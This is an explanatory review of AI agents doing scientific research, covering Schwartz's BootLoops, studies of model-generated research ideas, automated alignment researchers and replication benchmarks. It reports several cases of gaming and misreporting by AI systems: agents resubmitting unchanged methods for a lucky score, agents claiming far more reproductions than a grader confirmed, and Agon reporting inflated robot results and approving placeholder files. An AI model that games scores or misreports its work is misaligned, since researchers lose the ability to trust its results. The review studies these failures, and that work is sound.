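Claude had reported that people held the key about 85 milliseconds less just before a typo. Cohen looked at the full distribution of the times and saw that the median barely differed. A minority of extreme values, caused by the mechanics of keyboards, had skewed the average. In a hypothetical case, if a fault makes 5% of ordinary key presses look 1.7 seconds too long but affects none of the presses before a typo, the averages differ by 0.05 × 1,700 = 85 milliseconds, even if nobody types differently.

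According to a comment that Claude added to Cohen's post, it twice gave confident but wrong explanations when Cohen first raised his doubts. Once he had pointed to the problem, Claude quickly wrote the analyses that identified it precisely. A model's account of its own work is weak evidence, but Cohen also names the skewed distributions as an important oversight. He caught some coding errors himself, and a fresh instance of Claude that he asked for a review caught others.

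In the finished paper, Cohen and Claude report that people slow down after a typo. Earlier research had also found that people slow down before one, but Cohen and Claude did not. Their result seemed to depend on whether they used means or medians and whether they counted mistakes that came in bursts. The disagreement with earlier research gave them a reason to look harder at their own analysis choices.

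Cohen is not sure he saved any time. Each exchange was fast, but there were many, and he still had to check the output and decide what to do next. He points out that supervising students usually slows research down too, though the student learns something.

A reader who commented on his post describes using an AI-written script to design six primers, the short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction. The script got five right but reversed the sixth. Ordering them without catching the error would have wasted money, because the whole set would have been useless.

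### Choosing problems that suit the model

By the summer of 2026, Schwartz had changed his approach. The shoulder project had been exhausting because he had to keep correcting Claude's sentences and pulling it back from dead ends. Now he looked for what he calls Claude-shaped problems, which suit the model's strengths. Many fields are stuck on calculations that mathematicians or physicists already know how to do, and few people know both the field and the methods. A model has been trained on text about both and can write the code to connect them.

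The result was BootLoops, a free collection of programs for exact calculation that a language model can run and extend. In *BootLoops*, Schwartz (2026) explains that a human sets the targets and standards, the model plans the calculation and chooses the programs, and the programs compute every number. If a program is missing, the model writes one and tests it on cases with known answers before adding it to the collection. The model wrote about a hundred programs for the physics calculations alone. This procedure guards against invented coefficients like those in the shoulder project.

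Schwartz started with work he could judge. The first task was to bring together methods from his own and related papers, some available only as written descriptions, and reproduce the published results. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Claude reproduced the results of one of his papers in about 20 minutes, while the original code had taken him weeks to write. Claude also identified a step he had been doing inefficiently and showed him a better algorithm. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage, since the published paper already contained the method and the answer, both of which Schwartz had needed to work out.

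The next step was to calculate Feynman integrals that nobody had solved. Physicists use these integrals to predict the outcomes of particle collisions, and a hard one can be enough for a doctorate. DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the project, says that Claude kept to the easiest class of functions until Schwartz pushed it towards elliptic functions, which are much harder. Within a few weeks they had solved 30 integrals, 15 of them new.

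The known integrals served as a test of the method. The new ones could also be checked without relying on anyone's judgement, because a second program can evaluate the original integral numerically and anyone can compare the result with the proposed formula digit by digit. Agreement to 30 digits is practically impossible to get by accident or by adjusting a few parameters.

That check establishes that a formula is correct but not whether anyone needs it, and the second question became the main difficulty once Schwartz left physics.

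The best documented example is about tropical forests. In 2001, the ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed that tree species might rise and fall purely by chance. Under this "neutral theory", a tree's species does not affect how likely it is to reproduce or die. In 2005, Rampal Etienne derived an equation that in principle allowed an exact test, but large datasets required too much computation. Claude found that the BootLoops programs could handle the computation and applied the equation to census data from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The mix of species there was changing 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

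Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the calculation but said it would probably "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", who already knew that real forests change too much to fit the theory. Quanta Magazine reports that one of them, Chisholm, had found fluctuations orders of magnitude bigger than neutral theory predicts, and then learned at a talk in Panama that others had noticed the same thing.

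O'Dwyer suggested using the calculation as a baseline. If it gives exactly what chance would produce, ecologists can subtract that from the data and study what is left, which should reflect competition, selection and differences between species. Schwartz, O'Dwyer and Claude then built a simple model of the life history of trees. According to DeepTech, the model fits the Panama data well and they are now trying it on other forests. Schwartz joked that his part had shrunk to operating Claude and translating its formulas for O'Dwyer.

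Much the same happened in genetics. Claude solved a 1992 formula for how natural selection affects rare mutations and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. Schwartz could not tell whether this mattered, so he wrote to three biologists and eventually brought in his Harvard colleague Michael Desai. Desai liked the mathematics but thought the question was of limited interest, and proposed looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome. Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs in the genomes of 113 Gambians. Gene conversion, in which a cell copies a short stretch of DNA from one chromosome onto its partner, could explain about 95% of the pairs' departure from the standard model of ancestry. Most earlier analyses of this kind had ignored gene conversion, so if the result holds up, it could affect work from human prehistory to the search for disease genes.

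In both cases the technical work was sound as far as the experts could tell, but the questions were poorly chosen. Claude was also a poor judge of which questions were worth asking. It tended to choose old, highly cited debates, Zinner reports, and it claimed major findings in every field. Schwartz could see that these claims were often false in physics, but he had no way to challenge them in genetics. A researcher who uses a model to enter a new field therefore can't tell when a result is dull or wrong, and needs a colleague to check for both.

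BootLoops produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, and all of them are still being explored and verified. The toolkit paper gives results only for the physics integrals and one classical integral from mathematics. For the other fields, including ecology and genetics, it describes the methods. Schwartz has been a visiting researcher at Anthropic, which published his account, but BootLoops is his own project.

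### What gets written up

In all these projects, the data and often the code were already public. In most of them, the model reproduced a known result before it went further. The computer could run each attempt quickly, and someone who knew the subject looked at the output and was willing to say it was wrong. These conditions may not be enough to make other projects succeed.

Reproducing the old result first may be good advice, but successes alone cannot show this, because failed projects may have had the same features. charleslow's failed film-search replication also started from a published result. Testing the advice would require knowing how often projects fail with and without that step.

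Researchers are also far more likely to report successes than failures. Suppose 100 researchers try to extend a published result with an agent and 20 succeed. Half of those who succeed write about it, but only one in 20 of the others does, because a failed attempt leaves little to report. Readers then see 10 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 71% when the true rate is 20%. Published reports also exaggerate the time saved, because people are more likely to write about a project that took a week instead of a year than about one that took four days instead of five.

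Some of the selection happens before the work starts. Suwannik looked for papers whose code was public and ran in seconds, then let the agent choose the measure with the most room for improvement. Hall extended a study he had co-written. Schwartz and 19 collaborators began with about 400 candidate problems, by DeepTech's count, so the 36 manuscripts equal about 9% of that number. These choices are sensible if the aim is to get useful results, but they make it hard to say how the same agent would do on a paper picked at random.

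One remedy is to choose the list in advance. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, downloaded every replication package (the data and code behind an article) they could find for articles since 2000 in five leading economics journals, 4,452 in all. The model first tried to reproduce each article's results. In 496 articles (11%), it then made some calculation more than ten times faster, at similar or better accuracy. In Suwannik's collection, at least 3 of the 11 programs (27%) sped up that much. Eleven programs is a small sample and the fields differ, but a higher share is what one would expect if Suwannik's search had found the easier targets.

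The economics workflow also proposed an extension consistent with the original article's aims in 923 cases, or 21%. O'Dwyer's reaction suggests that some of these may not interest economists.

The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, 78% of the total. These are not necessarily mistakes, because part of the work was translating about 30,000 programs from commercial software into open-source languages, and different software can give different results for the same analysis. In the vote-by-mail audit, Straus and Claude Code both counted 1,998 observations, compared with 1,881 in the original paper, but the coefficients were identical. Straus attributed the difference in counts to how two statistics packages treat groups with only one member.

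Hall's test is less affected by selective reporting than most in one respect, because he released the paper before Straus had audited it. If the data had been full of mistakes, the failure would have been public. Cohen's report is useful for a similar reason, since he published it even though he doubted that he had saved any time.

A complete record of failed projects would still leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Cohen found the keyboard artefact because he looked at the distributions. If he hadn't, the paper would have gone online looking just as polished and been counted as a success. Measuring how often errors go unnoticed requires tests in which someone knows where the errors are, or controlled comparisons of teams replicating the same studies with and without a model.

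## Experiments on proposing and judging research ideas

In Schwartz's forest and genetics projects, the calculations held up but specialists found the original questions dull. Before calculating anything, someone has to come up with an idea, refine it until an experiment can test it, and predict whether the result will be worth the work. A chatbot may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. It can produce a hundred ideas in minutes, and most of them can be mediocre as long as someone can pick out the good ones. Picking them out is harder, because people get the best evidence about an idea only after doing the research.

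### Ratings on paper and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of research ideas from a language model and from experts. The study recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each, and 79 (some of them also writers) rated ideas without knowing where they came from. The model's ideas came from a program that, for each topic, looked up related papers, used the model to generate 4,000 short ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

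In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those ratings predicted how well the ideas would work once carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 experts an idea from either a person or the model. Each expert spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Without random assignment, good researchers might have chosen the better ideas, or the human ones.

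The table shows how average ratings on a ten-point scale changed between the proposal and the finished project, according to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Rating | Change for model ideas | Change for expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' for effectiveness on paper (6.00 to 4.83), but lower after people had done the experiments (4.13 to 4.78). The second difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't establish that the experts' ideas were better. It does show that the model's ideas lost the advantage they had on paper.

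One reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work. Reviewers of the finished paper can see the results, and they also notice missing comparisons and weak baselines that a proposal can leave vague. Si and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the people carrying out the ideas had changed them too much.

The fall was probably steeper because the program kept only the few ideas, out of thousands, that a model rated highest. Suppose an idea's appeal on paper is its real merit plus some misleading polish, and the two vary equally. An idea that looks 3 points better than average will then be only 1.5 points better, on average. If the human reviewers liked the same polish, they would have overrated the model's ideas in the same way. An expert who writes down a single idea has not picked it from thousands for how good it looks, and may also remember which similar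 methods failed.

The program used a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. But the problem with rating ideas on paper doesn't depend on the model, and it also applies to proposals written by people.

### When a score can sort the ideas

Si's program had to choose its ideas before anyone had tried them, but an agent that can run experiments can test ideas before choosing. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

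Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and a shared leaderboard, proposed a way to train the small model and wrote it up. After an automatic check of the code, it trained the model for about half an hour, got back a score and tried again. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

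(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that achieves 80%, 80% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%, so an agent gains little by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. They disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, regardless of its score.

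The best methods achieved 26% to 96% of the possible improvement. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the small model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

A search that uses a score like this can succeed even if most of the ideas are bad. If one idea in 50 is good, a batch of six has an 11% chance of containing a good one, and a batch of 150 has a 95% chance. Testing 150 ideas the way Si and colleagues did, at 100 hours each, would take 15,000 hours of expert work. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, an earlier experiment that also used a fixed score, agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers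 in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On jailbreaks, they needed 14.5 hours to beat a human idea that achieved only 10% of the possible improvement, but they eventually reached 67%. The agents' early ideas were evidently unremarkable, and most of the gain came from continuing to work on the problem.

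But the researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw a score, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. That can't explain the difference on jailbreaks, but it could matter where the agents' and researchers' scores were closer. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for a wider audience, gives 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for the human researchers. The 20% appears to be an average over the human ideas, the best of which achieved at least 51%.

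The study also has some evidence on refining an idea. In 30 further runs, the agents had to start from one of the researchers' ideas, implement it faithfully and then improve it, though they could abandon it after a fair try. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own starting point. The starting point may not matter much if an agent can make 150 attempts.

A researcher who can run only one experiment, by contrast, needs the idea to be good beforehand. Neither this study nor Si's tests how much a chatbot helps with that, although Liao and colleagues found that scientists with a specific question mostly ask for this kind of help. For now, the evidence is mostly cases like haewonc's, where planning with the agent turned a vague question about noisy training curves into a precise one.

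Relying on a score also has its own problems. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Researchers at Arcadia Impact report in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that the number an agent is raising often doesn't capture the point of the task. Each of their runs also produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, which often misled the people who looked through them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, which is itself a judgement about research ideas that the experiment doesn't score.

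### Choosing between proposals

Most proposals have no score that can be computed in half an hour. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals from their written descriptions, using expert preferences as the correct answers.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to build a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored one at least two points higher. The other two researchers, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion, agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the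 time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were statistically no better than chance. Even the 60% could be luck. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and the best of 19 guessers, one for each model in the comparison, would typically score close to 60%. However, Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting, which suggests that it was not just lucky.

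The models had trouble partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The instructions told both people and models not to do this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, which is only about three pairs. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. A researcher who wants a chatbot's opinion on two plans should probably ask twice, swapping the order, and be suspicious if the answer changes.

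### Expert labels as the truth

The 77% was reached after discussion and filtering, so it is not the score of an expert working alone. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only judgements made with strong confidence were counted, and rose further when only pairs with large differences in score were kept. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over. The models had no such discussion. A commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and thought that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

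We can estimate how reliable such labels are if we assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that researchers make mistakes independently and equally often. Two researchers who are each right with probability a then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% means each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark. At 53% agreement, each would be right 62% of the time.

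The assumption that mistakes are independent is optimistic. Si's reviewers, on average, also judged the model's ideas to be better, but the finished projects did not support that judgment. A model that had learned to copy those reviewers perfectly would have made the same mistake. TASTE may be especially vulnerable to this problem because all its proposals came from a model and had already been selected several times for looking good.

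The recorded discussions give some idea of what better labels would require. About 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which more time would fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could settle. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. No experiment can settle that, so some pairs may have no correct answer.

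### Do models lack taste?

Researchers often call the ability to recognise a promising idea in advance "taste", and many, including Schwartz, think models don't yet have it. TASTE is the most direct test of this view and only partly supports it. Models are poor at predicting which proposal a small group of safety researchers will prefer. But those researchers could hardly predict one another's first impressions, so it is less clear that they had an ability the models lacked.

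Using citations instead of expert opinion doesn't settle whether models have good research taste. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest, but citations also depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper. The models they tested, which are now old, performed near chance. They concluded that models did not have superhuman taste, but hesitated to say that the models' taste was clearly worse than a person's.

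On the other hand, the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic took real research sessions and compared the next step a model proposed with the one the researcher had chosen. Claude Opus 4.7's step was better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. This is a second-hand account, and the result depends heavily on who judged the steps. Choosing a next step is also easier than choosing a project, because the model can see what has already worked and what the researcher is trying to find out.

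O'Dwyer's response to the forest calculation is better evidence for human taste than any of the benchmarks, even though it is a single case. He knew what ecologists already accepted and what they could use. Much of what people call taste may be this kind of knowledge about a field, which a researcher can partly supply by telling the model what specialists already believe. It is unclear whether that would be enough. On TASTE, example preferences from the researchers helped some models and not others, and the models often drew crude conclusions from them about which techniques a particular person liked.

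### Whether the ideas become alike

A reviewer who rates ideas one at a time can't tell whether they resemble each other. In 2024, Si's program generated 4,000 short ideas for a topic, but only about 200 were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of model ideas with that of published papers.

Chen's agents also converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the small model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, as an influential earlier paper had suggested. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This convergence did not obviously hurt the results. Runs with more varied ideas did not score higher, and on two failures the agents switched to another approach when it worked better.

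Similar suggestions from a chatbot may harm the field more than the individual researcher. If a hundred groups ask the same model what to try next, each may get a sensible suggestion while the field explores a handful of directions instead of a hundred. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It is less clear how far this applies to researchers who bring their own questions and data, since the models in these experiments all started from much the same instructions.

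Asking for something unusual does seem to help. Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches in which another model rejected any method it did not judge novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a broader test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

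## Tests of writing and running experimental code

Chen's agents could try a hundred or more methods because a fixed program scored each one. In most projects, the researcher or the model has to write the scoring program, and nobody knows in advance what score it should give.

Research code is harder to test than ordinary software. If a payroll program withholds the wrong tax, someone can look up the right amount and write a test for it, but researchers run an experiment because they can't look up the answer. The description of what to build is usually incomplete too, since a methods section leaves out many of the researchers' choices. *PaperBenchX* (2026) says that "papers are not executable specifications". Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, notes that people typically discover the missing details only when they try to repeat the work. Kong, Sun and colleagues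 (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that a program can also run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm.

### A wrong comparison without an error message

Suppose a researcher has a new method for controlling a robot arm and asks an agent to compare it with an older method, the baseline. The agent finds last month's baseline results, from runs that allowed 200 steps per task, and then runs the new method with the current default of 300 steps. If both methods finish 60% of tasks within 200 steps and 75% within 300, the results will show 75% for the new method and 60% for the baseline, even though the two are equally good.

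Both programs work correctly, and a test of whether they count successes properly would pass. Statistics won't reveal the problem either. With 400 attempts per method, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25/400 + 0.60 × 0.40/400) ≈ 0.033,

so the 15-point gap is about 4.6 standard errors. More attempts would only make the false result look more certain. The researcher has to ask how many steps each method had, or say at the start that every method gets the same limit.

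### Benchmarks built from published papers

Benchmark builders can compare an agent's results with those in published papers. The tests differ mainly in how much of the original work the agent receives.

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's code and data and has to get the code running and reproduce the results. The leaderboard for the hard version, Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists several 2025 models at 33% to 38%. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *RECLAIM* that more recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark, leaving little room for improvement. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results its builders could reproduce from the released code. A high score therefore shows that an agent can install and run working research code, which used to take people a lot of time, but doesn't show what the agent does when part of the code is missing.

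Agents can now also write a missing part of a paper's code, and sometimes improve on the original. For FrontierCS 2, released in December 2026, researchers at Berkeley took the code behind 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implements each paper's main contribution. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beats the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each succeeded on 26, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

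These results are strong, and Suwannik's faster algorithms fit the same pattern. However, the rest of the original code stays in place, and the original version already runs on the paper's test cases. An agent here can hardly give the baseline a different step limit, because someone else has already set up the comparison.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce results from papers as their authors released them. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and for each one fixed in advance a single result to reproduce and a limit on computing time. For one paper, the agent had to reach an accuracy of 79.42%, within a stated tolerance, on a standard set of images. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded each run from 0 to 10 using the logs and outputs, treating the agent's own report as unverified. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction.

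| What the authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of the cost, so the best agents available would probably do better. They also did not have anyone reproduce the papers by hand. The closest human comparison they cite is an effort published in 2019 that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. That effort covered different papers and had no fixed computing budget, so the gap between 64% and 15% is only a rough guide.

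OpenAI's PaperBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, used only the harder setting. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that agents could not see the authors' code and had twelve hours to write their own, including a script that reran every experiment. The best agent earned 21% of the available points, a score that is now also out of date.

*PaperBenchX*, from October 2026, extends this kind of test beyond machine learning. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics, and many require specialist simulation software. The agent gets a paper, a description of which result to reproduce, the software, and a time limit with a median of seven hours. The evaluator then deletes all the agent's output, reruns its whole workflow without internet access, and scores only what the rerun produces. The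 score is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ,

where each s is the score from 0 to 1 on one criterion and the weights w add up to 1. A task counts as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9.

The best of ten agents, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results, and 71 were not reproduced by any agent. The agents' average scores were much higher, from 28% to 59%. According to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), a Chinese article on the benchmark, the agents earned about 63% of the points for building the scientific model and 62% for running it, but only 43% for analysing the output and showing that it supported the paper's claim. If that last stage carried 40% of the weight, an agent could score 60% on a result without reproducing it, by completing the other stages perfectly.

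An expert had already completed each task within its limits, so the tasks were possible. A more serious doubt is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models used by the ten agents, also judged the criteria that needed interpretation.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 46% of the tasks in FrontierCS 2 but only 14% in *PaperBenchX*. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to one cause, but it is what we would expect if agents are better at improving a well-defined experiment than at working out what the experiment was. OpenAI's figures for its own research are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

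### What benchmark scores leave out

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls the infrastructure for scoring task completion mature. A researcher with a new experiment has no such infrastructure, and can usually rely only on the agent's own report that the task is complete.

In *RECLAIM*, the agents' own reports of success were unreliable. The four agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the grader confirmed only 73 of the 400. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, of which the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when the grader confirmed 27. Computing and model use cost about $12 per run, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. Someone without the grader would also have to work out which runs had succeeded.

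Agents rarely failed because they ran out of computing time. The average failed run used 29% of its budget. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the numbers in the paper. When successful agents had to rebuild something, they checked that part against a published number before starting the compute-heavy run. Small trial runs were much less informative. Agents used them in 62% of the successful runs and 49% of the failed ones, probably because a trial run mainly shows that the code doesn't crash.

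Checking work against a published result does not always give a clear answer, even when people are involved. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and that participants fully reproduced 266, or 12%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

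Some of those conflicts may come from small-scale tests or missing materials, since many AI papers come without code, according to the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. But the conflicts also show that a paper leaves a lot of room for different experiments, so two teams can test the same claim with working code and disagree about whether it is true.

### Four papers with little supervision

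*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn machine learning ideas into papers with most of the supervision removed. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to develop ideas, plan experiments and judge results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper. One attempt produced a finished paper. The other three failed while the agent was running the experiment or when the results came in.

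Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure. Each example comes from one or more of the four attempts.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | In a project on the card game Hanabi, the coding model kept returning to an abandoned library, even after instructions to use another one. |
| Implementation drift | The idea was to combine tree search with a learned model of the environment. After an hour the program had done less than 1% of its training, so the agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method. |
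| Losing track of earlier decisions | The agent made up its own settings while writing code instead of using those in the plan. |
| Overexcitement | Drafts called the work the "first ever paper" in its area, whatever the results were. |
| Too little knowledge of the field | The system went ahead with a comparison although its baseline performed 95% below the published level. |
| Weak judgement about experiments | The system ran a test only once, with a single random seed, in a game so easy that neither method showed any meaningful failures. |

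The weak baseline, which would make almost any working method look good, shows how one failure can lead to others. The agent had unnecessarily rewritten an existing program in a more familiar software library. The new version passed zeros to the learning algorithm instead of the real rewards, so the part that estimates how good an action is had nothing to learn from.

The successful attempt tested whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot could reveal a jailbreak. The method missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreaks, and the system then sensibly changed the aim of the paper to explaining why the method fails. The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

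Even here, people did a good deal of the work. Trehan and Chopra had chosen this idea because it needed data analysis and no complicated training, after seeing the earlier attempts run into trouble. They noticed that some of the outputs were meaningless and edited the paper to tone down its claims. They had also written to the researchers whose papers the earlier ideas drew on. One replied that a proposed change was among the first things they had tried, and that it could lose details needed for control. Other experts warned that the tree-search idea would take a lot of computing, but the system later recommended it for a six-hour run on one graphics processor.

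With only four ideas, we can't tell how common each failure is, and the models date from 2025.

### What went wrong in Agon

A larger system ran into many of the same problems in 2026. Agon (Sun, Ren and colleagues, *AGON*, 2026) divides research among agents that plan experiments, write and run the code, and audit the results. It completed thousands of rounds in more than ten fields, and no human wrote any code.

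The agents often gave some models more attempts than others, or prepared the data differently, and then compared the scores as if the conditions had been the same. In a biology project, Agon compared methods for analysing single cells using raw counts for one dataset and standardised values for another. When both datasets were prepared the same way, the ranking of the methods reversed, and one that had seemed to fail completely became one of the best.

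Agon itself wrote the detailed accounts of the biology project and a robotics project, so they warrant more caution than the rest of the paper. According to its account of the robotics project, the aim was to train a program, called a router, to beat the best single robot controller by choosing among several weaker ones. The router was not supposed to use the best controller, but the code silently switched to it whenever the router's confidence was low. For weeks, the system reported the high success rates as progress. A researcher who thought the rates were too high traced them to the code, and the group had to discard about ten rounds of work.

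Like the earlier system, Agon kept reverting to outdated software libraries, even when the project's documentation named the right version. Its agents also lost track of results they had already produced. They scattered files across several servers and left some completed evaluations out of the summary table. The planning agent read the table but not the files, and concluded that those evaluations had never run.

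Other mistakes only wasted time. An agent that expected a job to take five hours would set an alarm for five hours later and find that the program had crashed after five seconds. An experienced researcher would check after a few minutes, because new code tends to fail right away.

The worst case in the robotics account combined several of these problems. More than thirty results files for the supposedly winning design contained only placeholders. The auditing agent counted the files without opening them and approved the results, and Agon drafted a paper. When the researchers later gave the same files to a single model and asked it only to decide the next step, it opened them and saw the problem immediately. Lack of ability evidently didn't cause the earlier failure, which Sun and colleagues attribute to each agent assuming that another had done the check.

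### Better models or better instructions

Some of these failures are becoming rarer. Progress on CORE-Bench suggests models have become much better at installing and running other people's code. In *RECLAIM*, on papers with code but no trained model, the agent with the highest average score got at least a partial result in 67% of runs, compared with 27% for the weakest. The two strongest agents were also less likely than the two weakest to rebuild a method without checking it.

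Training can improve a model's performance, as can size. Hughes reports that Faraday, a fairly small model trained specifically to replicate published research, did better on new replication tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some of the weaknesses in larger models may therefore be correctable with the right training.

Progress on complete reproductions is less clear. The four agents fully reproduced between 15% and 27% of the same papers, a much narrower range than for partial results. Stronger agents were no less likely to use the wrong released file, such as a different version of the trained model. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. A better agent might notice this, try both settings and report the difference, but it can't determine from the text which one the authors used.

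In another 76 runs, the agents followed the method faithfully and still got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these mismatches were the agents' fault, because ordinary variation between runs or an error in the original paper could also have caused them.

A rough test for separating the two causes is whether a competent stranger given the same instructions might have done the same thing. If the plan calls for tree search and the agent builds something simpler without saying so, the agent is at fault. But if the researcher only wrote "compare it with the baseline", a careful new student might also have reused last month's results. Such a student might also have used the outdated county rule that Claude Code used in the vote-by-mail study.

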